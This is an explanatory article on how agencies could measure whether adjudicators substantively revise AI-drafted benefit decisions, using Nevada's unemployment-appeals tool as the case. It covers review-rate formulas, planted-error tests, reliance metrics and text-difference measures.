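# Measuring whether adjudicators substantively revise AI-generated draft decisions

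## AI-drafted decisions and the question of real review

An AI-drafted decision is an official ruling whose first complete draft comes from an AI system. A human official reviews the draft, makes any needed changes, and signs it, which gives it legal force. Some courts and public agencies have begun to work this way because writing decisions takes trained people a long time, and people claiming benefits are often short of money while they wait. The official's review is the main safeguard against the AI's mistakes, but how much it protects against them depends on what the official does before signing, which is hard to observe.

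Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) hired Google to supply a tool that drafts rulings for its unemployment appeals officials. In September 2024, Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the system as the first of its kind in the country.

### What an adjudicator decides

A worker who has lost a job applies for unemployment benefits, and the agency grants or refuses them. Someone who disputes the result can appeal to an adjudicator, who decides the case and signs the decision. Depending on the agency, the adjudicator may be a judge, a hearing officer or a claims examiner; in Nevada it is an appeals referee. The referee holds a hearing where all sides present evidence and testimony, then issues a written decision within 30 days, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals.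 Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

Written decisions have a fairly standard structure. According to *Minutes 07.24.2024* (2024) from the Cal/OSHA Appeals Board, which hears workplace-safety appeals in California, the judge summarizes the evidence, makes findings of fact on every issue and gives reasons for the result. Benefit decisions follow much the same pattern, with findings of fact, a legal rule, reasoning that applies the rule to the facts, and a disposition (whether benefits are granted, denied or reduced).

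Take an invented case. A warehouse worker loses her job after missing shifts.

- **Findings of fact:** she missed three shifts in April without calling in, after a written warning.
- **Legal rule:** a worker whom an employer discharges for misconduct connected with the work cannot collect benefits.
- **Reasoning:** repeated absence without notice, after a warning, amounts to misconduct.
- **Disposition:** benefits denied.

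Checking these parts takes different kinds of work. A referee who sat through the hearing may notice from memory that a finding misstates the testimony, but memory is little help in checking a statute the referee has never used or an exhibit that nobody discussed aloud. An error high in the list also affects the parts below it. If the worker did call in on two of the three days, the reasoning may fail, and the denial with it.

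### How the Nevada tool makes a draft

Nevada's tool works from transcripts of hearings held over Zoom and the documents that the parties submit as evidence, according to Route Fifty's May 2025 article *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant passages from a chosen database and a language model then uses them to write its answer. Nevada's database holds the state's unemployment law and earlier appeals cases. The tool produces a recommended decision, with analysis, to approve, deny or modify the claim.

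The referee then checks the findings and the cited law. A referee who agrees signs and issues the decision. If the referee disagrees, they revise the document and DETR investigates the discrepancy, its director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo. That investigation could provide valuable information about the tool's errors. But because only disagreement triggers an investigation, a busy referee has a small reason to agree.

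Nevada DETR wrote in *Transforming Public Service*, its 2025 entry for a state technology award, that referees keep full authority over and accountability for every final decision. The Nevada Independent reported that two state workers take part in the process and that the referee signs off.

The contract, which state officials approved in August 2024, required the system to reach a 90 percent success rate, measured by whether state workers judged its decisions correct. The state hoped for a somewhat higher rate. A tool that just met the requirement would produce about 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000, and a referee who signed every draft would issue all 100. If the workers who graded the test drafts missed errors, the true success rate is lower than the measured one.

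When staff tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the appeal documents. Sewell said the agency had fixed both problems, but that teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

Accounts of when the tool went into use conflict. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, described it to Route Fifty in the present tense, and the state estimated that it had made the process four times faster. Nevada DETR reported an equivalent figure, a cut in turnaround time of up to 75 percent. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the rollout and that DETR planned to start using the tool in the coming weeks. The 2025 figures most likely describe trials, so they should not be counted as results from live cases.

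The tool can't account for much of the drop in the pandemic backlog, although Stanfield linked the two. Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024, a month after the contract's approval, that the queue had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000.

The rollout seems to have gone ahead. Later in 2026, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, that DETR had rolled out the tool. The column has no figures from live use, and none of these accounts reports how many drafts referees have changed or what they changed.

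### Five minutes to draft, ten to thirty to check

Officials have promoted the tool on speed, but their estimates of review time differ. The headline figure is a ruling in five minutes, compared with anything from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review can add between 10 and 30 minutes. Ten months earlier, Stanfield had told Route Fifty that the draft would take two minutes and the referee's check for errors another three to five. The two officials may have had different cases in mind, or the agency may have learned in testing that checking takes longer than it had hoped.

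Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that "the time savings they're looking for only happens if the review is very cursory." This holds for simple cases. Stanfield said a referee could write a very simple determination in 15 minutes, so a review of 10 to 30 minutes would save at most five minutes and could take 15 minutes longer than writing the decision from scratch. But a case with many witnesses and exhibits can take up to a day to write up, and half an hour of review would still save most of that day.

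Half an hour may not be enough for such a case. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, that makes a transcript of about 45,000 words, or some three hours of reading. A referee with 30 minutes cannot reread it. Stanfield answered that referees took part in the hearing and know what they are looking for, and they do come to the draft knowing far more than a stranger would. But that knowledge is mostly about the testimony. Testing turned up two faults, a wrong statute and overlooked documents, and a referee who remembers the hearing well could easily miss either.

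The pressure on referees to work quickly may matter as much as the time they have for review. Driscoll argued that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts knows they have become the bottleneck in a process built for speed. State senator Skip Daly worried about habit: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Both are describing automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when contrary evidence is available. But these are predictions, and neither man offered observations of Nevada's referees at work.

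### Surface edits, substantive revisions and rubber-stamping

When a referee changes a draft, the kind of change matters more than the amount. A surface edit alters wording, order or format but not the content of the decision. If the draft in the warehouse case reads "the employer terminated the claimant's employment on April 22" and the referee changes it to "the employer discharged the claimant on April 22," the sentence is shorter but its meaning is the same.

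A substantive revision changes the disposition, a finding of fact, the legal rule applied or the reasoning that supports the result. For example, a draft might deny a worker benefits for misconduct after finding three unexplained absences. The referee sees in the employer's phone log that the worker called in on two of those days, corrects the finding, concludes that one unexplained absence is not misconduct, and grants benefits. This revision changes the finding, the reasoning and the disposition, but not the legal rule.

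A revision can be substantive without changing who wins. If the referee had corrected the finding but still thought the remaining absence serious enough for a denial, the worker would have lost on an accurate account of the facts and could have based any further appeal on it. A substantive revision can also be short. Replacing "discharged the claimant" with "accepted the claimant's resignation" takes four words and moves the case from the law on misconduct to the law on quitting.

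Rubber-stamping means signing a draft without checking it closely enough to catch an error. An unchanged draft does not prove rubber-stamping, because the referee may have checked it against the record and found it correct. Edits do not prove scrutiny either, since a referee can polish the prose throughout a decision without opening the exhibits.

### Why the law cares about token review

Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney with Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If an AI-generated draft contains an invented fact and the referee signs it, a Nevada claimant may be unable to get the decision overturned in court. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who studies legal AI, said that once a person has edited a machine's recommendation, officials and courts may struggle to establish where an error began.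 This is even harder if the agency has not kept the original draft.

Driscoll's column draws on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court's framework for constitutional due process in benefit cases. Courts applying it weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful deprivation and the government's interest in efficiency. Effective review of an AI-generated draft lowers that risk, while signing the draft out of habit leaves it unchanged.

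European data protection law does not govern Nevada's appeals, but it deals with the problem more directly and has produced the most developed tests of what counts as human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance where national law authorizes the practice and provides safeguards. The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, because an organization can have an employee approve whatever the computer produces.

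In guidelines they revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture." The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

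Britain has since put a version of this test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act also relaxed the limits on most automated decisions, but it requires safeguards such as the chance to contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has advised in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely.

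In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. By the same logic, an AI draft might count as the decision if the official who signs it relies on it heavily enough. That would extend the ruling, however, because the case concerned a score that one company sold to another rather than an agency's internal draft.

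The facts behind the judgment also show how hard the legal standard is to apply. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. This is good evidence that the bank relied on the scores, but it does not show whether its staff would have noticed a wrong score.

European regulators look partly for reviewers with the authority and competence to depart from a draft. An agency can show this with job descriptions and training records, and DETR says Nevada's referees have that authority and competence. Those records cannot establish whether a particular referee considered the relevant material before signing a particular decision. That requires evidence of whether the referee would have changed the draft if it had been wrong.

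Two referees could each receive the same 50 correct drafts and sign them all unchanged, even if one compared every draft with the exhibits and looked up every statute while the other signed without reading. Their decisions would be identical and correct, so nobody could tell from them which referee had reviewed the drafts. The decisions could differ only if some drafts were wrong, and in live work nobody has marked which ones are.

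## What a rate of changes can and cannot prove

When some drafts are wrong, an agency can count how many its adjudicators change. That count depends on both the quality of the drafts and the care of the review, so a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other.

### The change-rate formula

Call a draft wrong if it needs a substantive revision and right if it does not. The change rate, meaning the share of drafts that the adjudicator substantively revises, then depends on three quantities:

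- **e**, the share of drafts that are wrong
- **d**, the share of wrong drafts that the adjudicator changes (the catch rate)
- **f**, the share of right drafts that the adjudicator changes

The adjudicator corrects a share *ed* of all drafts and needlessly changes a share (1 − *e*)*f*, so:

change rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

After review, the remaining errors are the wrong drafts that the adjudicator missed and the right drafts that the adjudicator spoiled:

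error left = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This second formula assumes that changing a wrong draft makes it right. That holds for a disposition with only two possible results, such as grant or deny. It can fail for findings of fact, since an adjudicator can replace one mistaken date with another.

Now compare a careful reviewer who receives good drafts with a careless reviewer who receives poor ones. Each handles 10,000 drafts.

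| | Careful reviewer, good drafts | Careless reviewer, poor drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts (*e*) | 400 (4%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Wrong drafts changed (*d*) | 360 (90% of wrong drafts) | 400 (20% of wrong drafts) |
| Right drafts changed (*f*) | 48 (0.5% of right drafts) | 8 (0.1% of right drafts) |
| All drafts changed | 408 (4.08%) | 408 (4.08%) |
| Decisions still wrong | 88 (0.9%) | 1,608 (16.1%) |

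The two reviewers change drafts at the same rate, but the careless one issues 18 times as many wrong decisions as the other. Collecting more cases would not distinguish them, because their change rates would still match.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. An AI system makes recommendations in ten yes-or-no cases and gets seven right, and a person overrides three of the ten. If those three are the AI's mistakes, all ten final decisions are correct. If the AI was right in all three, only four final decisions are correct. The same override rate can therefore result in final accuracy as low as 40 percent or as high as 100 percent. The range narrows as the AI improves. At 90 percent accuracy, the level that Nevada's contract required, a person who overrides 10 percent of recommendations ends up between 80 and 100 percent.

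The change rate is much more useful to an agency that has measured *e* separately. Adjudicators cannot correct more drafts than they change, so the catch rate cannot exceed the change rate divided by *e*. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong and adjudicators change 3 percent, they catch at most 30 percent of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing its output, and recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate.

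A high change rate does not prove that adjudicators review drafts well. An adjudicator who changes 10 percent of drafts when 10 percent are wrong may have changed correct drafts and missed the errors in others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and advises agencies to review individual cases as well.

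### Better drafts mean fewer changes

If the vendor improves the drafting model, the careful reviewer will change fewer drafts while working in the same way and just as soundly. When 20 percent of drafts are wrong, this reviewer changes 18.4 percent of all drafts. The change rate falls to 9.5 percent when 10 percent are wrong, 4.1 percent when 4 percent are, and 1.4 percent when 1 percent are.

A reviewer who grows careless can produce the same decline. If 20 percent of drafts stay wrong but the careful reviewer slips into the careless reviewer's habits, the change rate falls from 18.4 to 4.1 percent. A manager who saw only the falling rate could not tell whether the drafts had improved or the reviewers had become less careful.

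A minimum change rate would be a poor remedy, because it would push adjudicators into needless changes as the tool improved. Even without a minimum, needless changes make up a larger share of all changes when drafts are good. If 1 percent of 10,000 drafts are wrong, the careful reviewer corrects 90 of them but makes about 50 correct drafts wrong, so more than a third of the changes do harm.

### What would tell the two reviewers apart

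An agency can't tell careful reviewers from careless ones without finding out which drafts or decisions were wrong. It can do this with known errors, an independent second decision on the same file, or a later outside check.

The most direct method is a planted-error test. The agency puts mistakes into drafts and counts how many the reviewer corrects, which gives *d*. Changes to drafts that the agency knows to be right give *f*. Out of 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 45 and the careless one about 10. Experiments on AI advice often report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0 percent of incorrect advice that came without an explanation and 37.7 percent of incorrect advice that came with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

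A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they fail to notice errors, or because they half-notice them and let them stand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes error detection as identifying the system's faulty behavior and then deciding whether to override it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate ability from reluctance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people's acceptance of correct and incorrect advice. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the careless reviewer would catch 37 percent of wrong drafts instead of 20 if they were as willing as the careful reviewer to risk a needless change. Most of the gap between 20 and 90 percent therefore comes from a weaker ability to tell wrong drafts from right ones, which encouraging them to speak up would not fix.

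An independent second decision is made by another adjudicator, who decides the same file without seeing the draft or the signed decision. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for unemployment claims in Colorado. The researchers sampled 200 past claims and assigned each to four of eight adjudicators, two with an AI tool and two without. Quality reviewers then compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The tool drafted follow-up questions for workers and employers rather than decisions, but the design would suit decisions equally well.

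The second adjudicator does not have to be perfect. Suppose this person reaches the wrong disposition in 10 percent of cases, independently of the first adjudicator. They would then disagree with about 11 percent of the careful reviewer's signed decisions and 23 percent of the careless reviewer's. In a sample of 200 files from each, that is roughly 21 disagreements with the careful reviewer and 46 with the careless one.

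The second adjudicator has to apply the same standard as the first. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration had two of its units review the files behind 3,600 disability decisions by its judges. One unit applied the standards that govern the state agencies, which decide claims before they reach a judge. When that unit disagreed with a judge, the cause could have been the different standard rather than a lack of care by the judge.

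Outside checks include appeals, which cover only contested cases, and audits, which can sample cases at random. Magesh and colleagues note that federal and state quality teams already audit a random sample of unemployment eligibility determinations every quarter. Those audits could measure the error that remains after review, provided the auditors judge each file afresh.

### How often two people disagree

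Careful adjudicators often disagree, even without an AI draft. The rate at which they disagree on the same files gives a baseline for how often adjudicators who judge independently should depart from a draft.

*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) estimated this rate for judges at Canada's Federal Court, who hear appeals from people refused refugee status. Judges who approved the same share of claimants disagreed on about 13 percent of cases. Because approvals were rare, a colleague with a similar approval rate would have rejected 58 percent of the average judge's approvals. A later version of the paper, using a different method, estimated that judges disagreed on at least 17 percent of appeals, although they approved only 14 percent.

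Disability assessors also disagree with one another. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* describes two studies in which four psychiatrists independently assessed each claimant's capacity for work. Agreement was 0.43 in one study and 0.44 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the researchers had trained the psychiatrists more intensively before the second. In the United States, GAO's *Social Security Disability*, a 1997 report from Congress's audit agency, found that judges were far more likely than state examiners to decide that claimants could not work, even on the same evidence in the same case.

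None of these figures can serve as a baseline for unemployment appeals, which raise different questions. An agency also cannot work out its own baseline from the grant rates it already publishes. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* shows that those rates only set limits on how often judges would disagree. If one judge grants 20 percent of cases and another would grant 35 percent of the same cases, they disagree on at least 15 percent and at most 55 percent. Two judges who would each grant half of the same cases might agree on all of them or none. To measure its baseline, the agency has to give the same files to two adjudicators, without drafts, and compare their decisions.

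The right benchmark for a change rate is lower than the rate at which two people disagree. When two people disagree, either may have departed from the usual view, but a good draft might match that view every time. If each person departs from it independently and equally often, a 13 percent disagreement rate between people implies that each would disagree with such a draft about 7 percent of the time.

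If adjudicators change the disposition in 1 percent of cases, they are probably deferring to the draft in some of the others, signing results they would not have reached alone. That deference could be harmless. Fischman distinguishes error from indeterminacy, where the law does not require a unique result. An adjudicator who accepts the draft in an indeterminate case makes no legal error, and claimants with similar cases may get more consistent treatment. In Colorado, quality reviewers rated the unaided work of two adjudicators well below that of their colleagues, and the gap disappeared when everyone used the tool.

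More agreement can also mean more errors. Fischman imagines a court where two judges decide every case the same wrong way. Adding a third judge who is always right increases disagreement and lowers the error rate. Adjudicators who all defer to a bad draft would be just as consistent as the first two judges.

### Judging one adjudicator

A run of unchanged drafts is a warning sign that an adjudicator may be rubber-stamping. How long the run must be to count as evidence depends on how many drafts need changing. If a share *p* of drafts need changing and a sound reviewer changes exactly those, the chance of no changes in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

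If 10 percent of drafts need a change, a reviewer who catches every error and makes no needless changes has about a 4 percent chance of changing nothing in 30 cases, and a 0.5 percent chance in 50. If the reviewer catches only 90 percent of errors, the chances rise to 6 percent and 0.9 percent.

These odds depend heavily on the quality of the drafts. If only 2 percent need changing, a sound reviewer has a 36 percent chance of changing nothing in 50 cases, and that chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until 149 cases. The cases must also be typical. An adjudicator who handles mostly undisputed layoffs will see fewer wrong drafts than a colleague who handles misconduct, so comparisons between adjudicators work best when the agency assigns cases at random.

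Screening a whole office can also flag adjudicators who review their drafts properly. Suppose 100 adjudicators have 30 cases each, and five of them sign every draft without reviewing it while the other 95 review theirs properly. All five will show no changes, but so will about four of the 95, by luck alone. Nearly half of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. A run of unchanged drafts is therefore a good reason to look at someone's files, but it is weak evidence for disciplining them.

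Making some changes does not prove that an adjudicator reviews carefully either, since the careless reviewer in the example changes about one draft in 25. Measuring the catch rate requires wrong drafts, which accumulate slowly. At a 10 percent error rate, 200 decisions contain about 20 wrong drafts. Catching 18 of them is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

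Researchers who study AI advice have met the same problem. They call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Many also reported the agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the AI's) or the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. For numerical answers, such as a benefit amount, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift toward the AI's figure.

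*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures of such reliance. Both require the person to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

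Researchers tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants accepted correct advice in 30 percent of cases where their first answer was wrong, and resisted incorrect advice in 72 percent of cases where their first answer was right. When the system highlighted the words behind its prediction, acceptance of correct advice rose to 39 percent, while resistance to incorrect advice barely changed.

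Relative self-reliance resembles the catch rate, but it covers only wrong drafts in cases the adjudicator would have decided correctly alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Leaving these cases out makes sense for studying influence, but it omits errors that matter to claimants, because a benefit denial is just as wrong when the adjudicator and the draft made the same mistake.

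*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of losing accuracy. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both recommendations and always picks the one with the better expected result. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The paper calculates discrimination loss by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best cases.

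Someone who signs every draft has only reliance loss, but other people's loss may have a different source. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so advice to trust the AI less would have helped little.

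Both methods need the person's own answer before the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues avoid this by using three overall rates: the AI's accuracy, the share of recommendations that people accept, and the accuracy of the final decisions. For two-way dispositions, their equations can be rearranged to give the catch rate from the quantities at the start of this section:

*d* = (change rate + *e* − error left) ÷ 2*e*

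For the careless reviewer, this is (0.0408 + 0.20 − 0.1608) ÷ 0.40 = 0.2, the correct catch rate. An agency could therefore estimate the catch rate by auditing a random sample of drafts and the resulting decisions.

Schoeffer and colleagues also offer a single score for the quality of reliance, but it is a bad test for rubber-stamping because it measures how well people choose what to override, given how often they do so. The careless reviewer scores 0.98, higher than the careful one's 0.90, because 400 of the careless reviewer's 408 changes were corrections and the 1,600 missed errors hardly affect the score.

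| Measure | What an agency would need |
|---|---|
| Switch fraction | Adjudicator's first decision, draft, final decision |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | The same three, plus the correct result |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss (Guo and colleagues) | The same four, plus the case information and a value for each kind of outcome |
| Catch rate from overall rates (Schoeffer and colleagues) | Change rate, accuracy of drafts, accuracy of final decisions |

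The formulas apply to adjudicators better than the published results do, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, not trained officials.

Collecting a first decision would usually mean doing the work that the draft was supposed to save. In Nevada's process, though, the referee has already held the hearing when the draft arrives, and could record a provisional disposition in one line before opening it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a record of this kind. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can anchor on their first guess, so recording one might change the review itself. An agency could test for this by asking for the record in a random sample of cases and comparing change rates with the rest.

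## Measuring the difference between draft and final text

The change rate counts substantive revisions, so measuring it requires finding the changes in each decision and separating the substantive ones from surface edits. If an agency keeps both the draft and the final decision, software can easily find the changes in every case. Identifying the substantive ones is harder because the common formulas count only characters or words.

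If a referee deletes "not" from "the claimant is not eligible" in a 1,200-word draft denying benefits, the edit changes 0.08 percent of the words and reverses the decision. A referee who instead rewords 300 words in a plainer style, without altering any fact, rule, reason or result, changes 25 percent of the words with no legal effect.

### Counting edits

Levenshtein distance, the standard form of edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A program finds it by filling in a grid. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* units of the draft and the first *j* units of the final text, where a unit is either a character or a word. Reducing *i* units to nothing takes *i* deletions, so D(*i*, 0) = *i*, and by the same logic D(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other cell depends on its neighbors:

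D(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, and D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*

Here *c* is 0 if the two units match and 1 if they do not. The three options correspond to deleting a unit, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The last cell holds the distance between the full texts. Changing "is not eligible" to "is eligible" only requires deleting "not," so the distance is one word, or four characters including a space.

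Long texts collect more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide by length. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, divided the character distance by the length of the longer text, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. Translation researchers use the translation edit rate (TER), which works on words and counts moving a block of them as one edit:

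TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) ÷ words in the reference text

The measure is called HTER, with H for "human," when the reference is the machine's output after a person has corrected it. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (Minder, Mestivier and Kübler, 2026) describes it as an automatic way to evaluate such corrections.

The percentage also depends on which words count toward the total length. If 400 of the 1,200 words are a standard notice of appeal rights that nobody edits, the referee who reworded 300 words changed 37.5 percent of the text that was open to change. Leaving such boilerplate in the comparison makes edited drafts look less edited than they were.

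A distance measures how much the text changed but not where. A diff algorithm locates the changes by lining up the two texts. The widely used Myers algorithm finds the shortest list of deletions and insertions that turns the draft into the final text, which keeps as many words as possible in their original order. Software can then report a deletion next to an insertion as a replacement. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used a word-level diff to find 1,804 changes in 314 sections of AI-drafted medical notes.

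Neither Levenshtein distance nor a basic diff recognizes a move. If a referee shifts a 100-word paragraph up the page without altering it, the diff shows 100 words deleted and 100 inserted. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that handles moves better. It borrows a method from file compression, which splits a text into phrases, each the longest match with something earlier in the text:

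distance = phrases in (draft followed by final text) − phrases in draft

If the measure matches repeated text, moving a paragraph adds only about a phrase's worth of difference between the draft and the final text. Deleting "not" also adds very little, so a reversal of meaning still registers as one of the smallest possible edits.

All of these methods compare only the draft and the final text, so they also miss work that leaves the wording unchanged. If a referee rewrites a paragraph, checks it against the exhibits and restores the original wording, the edit distance for that paragraph is zero.

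### Trigram overlap and sentence embeddings

Another approach is to ask how many short sequences the texts share. A trigram here means three consecutive words, and a common score is:

trigram overlap = trigrams in both texts ÷ trigrams in either text

A text of 1,200 words has 1,198 trigrams. Deleting one "not" removes the three trigrams that contain it and creates two new ones, so 1,195 of the 1,200 trigrams found in either version appear in both. Rewording 300 words gives a much lower score, and how much lower depends on where those words are. Changes to adjacent words mostly affect the same trigrams, whereas if every fourth word changes, almost every change affects three trigrams that no other change does.

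| | Delete "not" | Reword 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 1 | 300 |
| Share of words edited | 0.08% | 25% |
| Trigram overlap | 0.996 | 0.60 (one block) to 0.14 (every fourth word) |
| Disposition | Reversed | Unchanged |

The figures assume that each new word replaces one old word and that no trigram occurs twice. Trigram overlap is good at showing whether long passages of the draft survived intact, but like a word count, it ranks the two edits in the wrong order.

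Sentence embeddings are an attempt to compare meaning instead. A language model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

|A| and |B| are the vectors' lengths, and a score of 1 means that they point the same way. The reworded decision should score close to 1, which is a real improvement on counting words. The trouble is that the reversed decision will score close to 1 as well.

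Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine embedding models on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity," its negation, and a paraphrase that human raters had scored as almost identical in meaning. Eight of the models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, with scores of 0.93 to 0.97, and the ninth placed them equally close. Across a larger set of sentence pairs, the models did better when the paraphrase was very close in meaning, ranking it above the negation 77 percent of the time. When people had rated the paraphrase only roughly similar, the models ranked the negation higher about half the time.

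Numbers may be lost just as easily. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), researchers added small random disturbances to the vector of a sentence from a federal regulation and turned the result back into text. All ten attempts kept the topic but changed the cost range. A range of $7.7 million to $87 million became $77 million to $87 million in several versions and $7,700 to $8,700 in another. The step that turns vectors back into text may have caused some of these errors. Still, the test suggests that two sentences with very different dollar amounts can have nearly the same vector, which is a serious weakness for checking benefit awards.

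The scale is also easy to misread. Small and colleagues defined "semantic change" as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and reported a semantic change of 2.4 percent for doctors who edited 31.5 percent of the AI-drafted summaries. Cao found that one family of models gave similarity scores of 0.6 or more even to sentences that people considered unrelated. Small differences near the top of the scale may therefore matter a great deal, and a semantic change of 2.4 percent does not mean that 97.6 percent of the meaning survived.

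*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a retraining method that pushes a sentence's vector away from its negation and toward a hedged version, so that "I will go to school" ends up closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school." This would make a deleted "not" easier to detect. But it might also hide a change from "the claimant quit" to "the claimant probably quit," which may reflect a referee's doubts about the evidence.

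### Sorting changes by purpose

*Analyzing Revision*, a 1981 paper by Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, divides changes to a text into surface changes, which leave its information intact, and meaning changes, which add information or remove something that a reader could not infer from what remains. It then divides meaning changes by whether they would alter a summary of the text. Deleting "not" would alter any summary of a benefit decision. Correcting the date of discharge might not, although the date can determine which weeks of benefits a worker receives. Both would count as substantive revisions, so for decisions the distinction between surface and meaning changes matters more than the distinction between the two kinds of meaning change.

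To apply a distinction like this, an agency has to break the diff into single-purpose edits. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic edit as the smallest change that serves one intention. If a referee corrects the number of absences in both a finding and the reasoning, the two changes count as one atomic edit. Changing "terminated" to "discharged" in one of those sentences is a separate atomic edit.

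People can then label each edit, though not with perfect consistency. Guo, Hu and colleagues grouped their changes into 713 units of whole sentences, and eight trained coders marked each unit for changes to clinical content, terminology or style. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

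The average was 0.568, where 1 is perfect, even after rounds of practice and discussion. Their categories would also need to change for legal work. They filed a change from "due to" to "likely due to" under language and style, but in a benefit decision the same edit could weaken the finding that misconduct caused the discharge.

A language model can label far more edits than people can. Jeong and colleagues had one extract and label simulated edits to AI-written hospital summaries, then compared its labels with those of nurse practitioners. The model agreed with these experts on 18 of 24 edits about whether the edit changed clinical content. This question is the closest match to the distinction between substantive and surface edits. With so few edits, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 90 percent. Agreement fell to 13 of 25 on whether an edit reflected one clinician's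 personal preference, but the experts often disagreed with each other on that question too.

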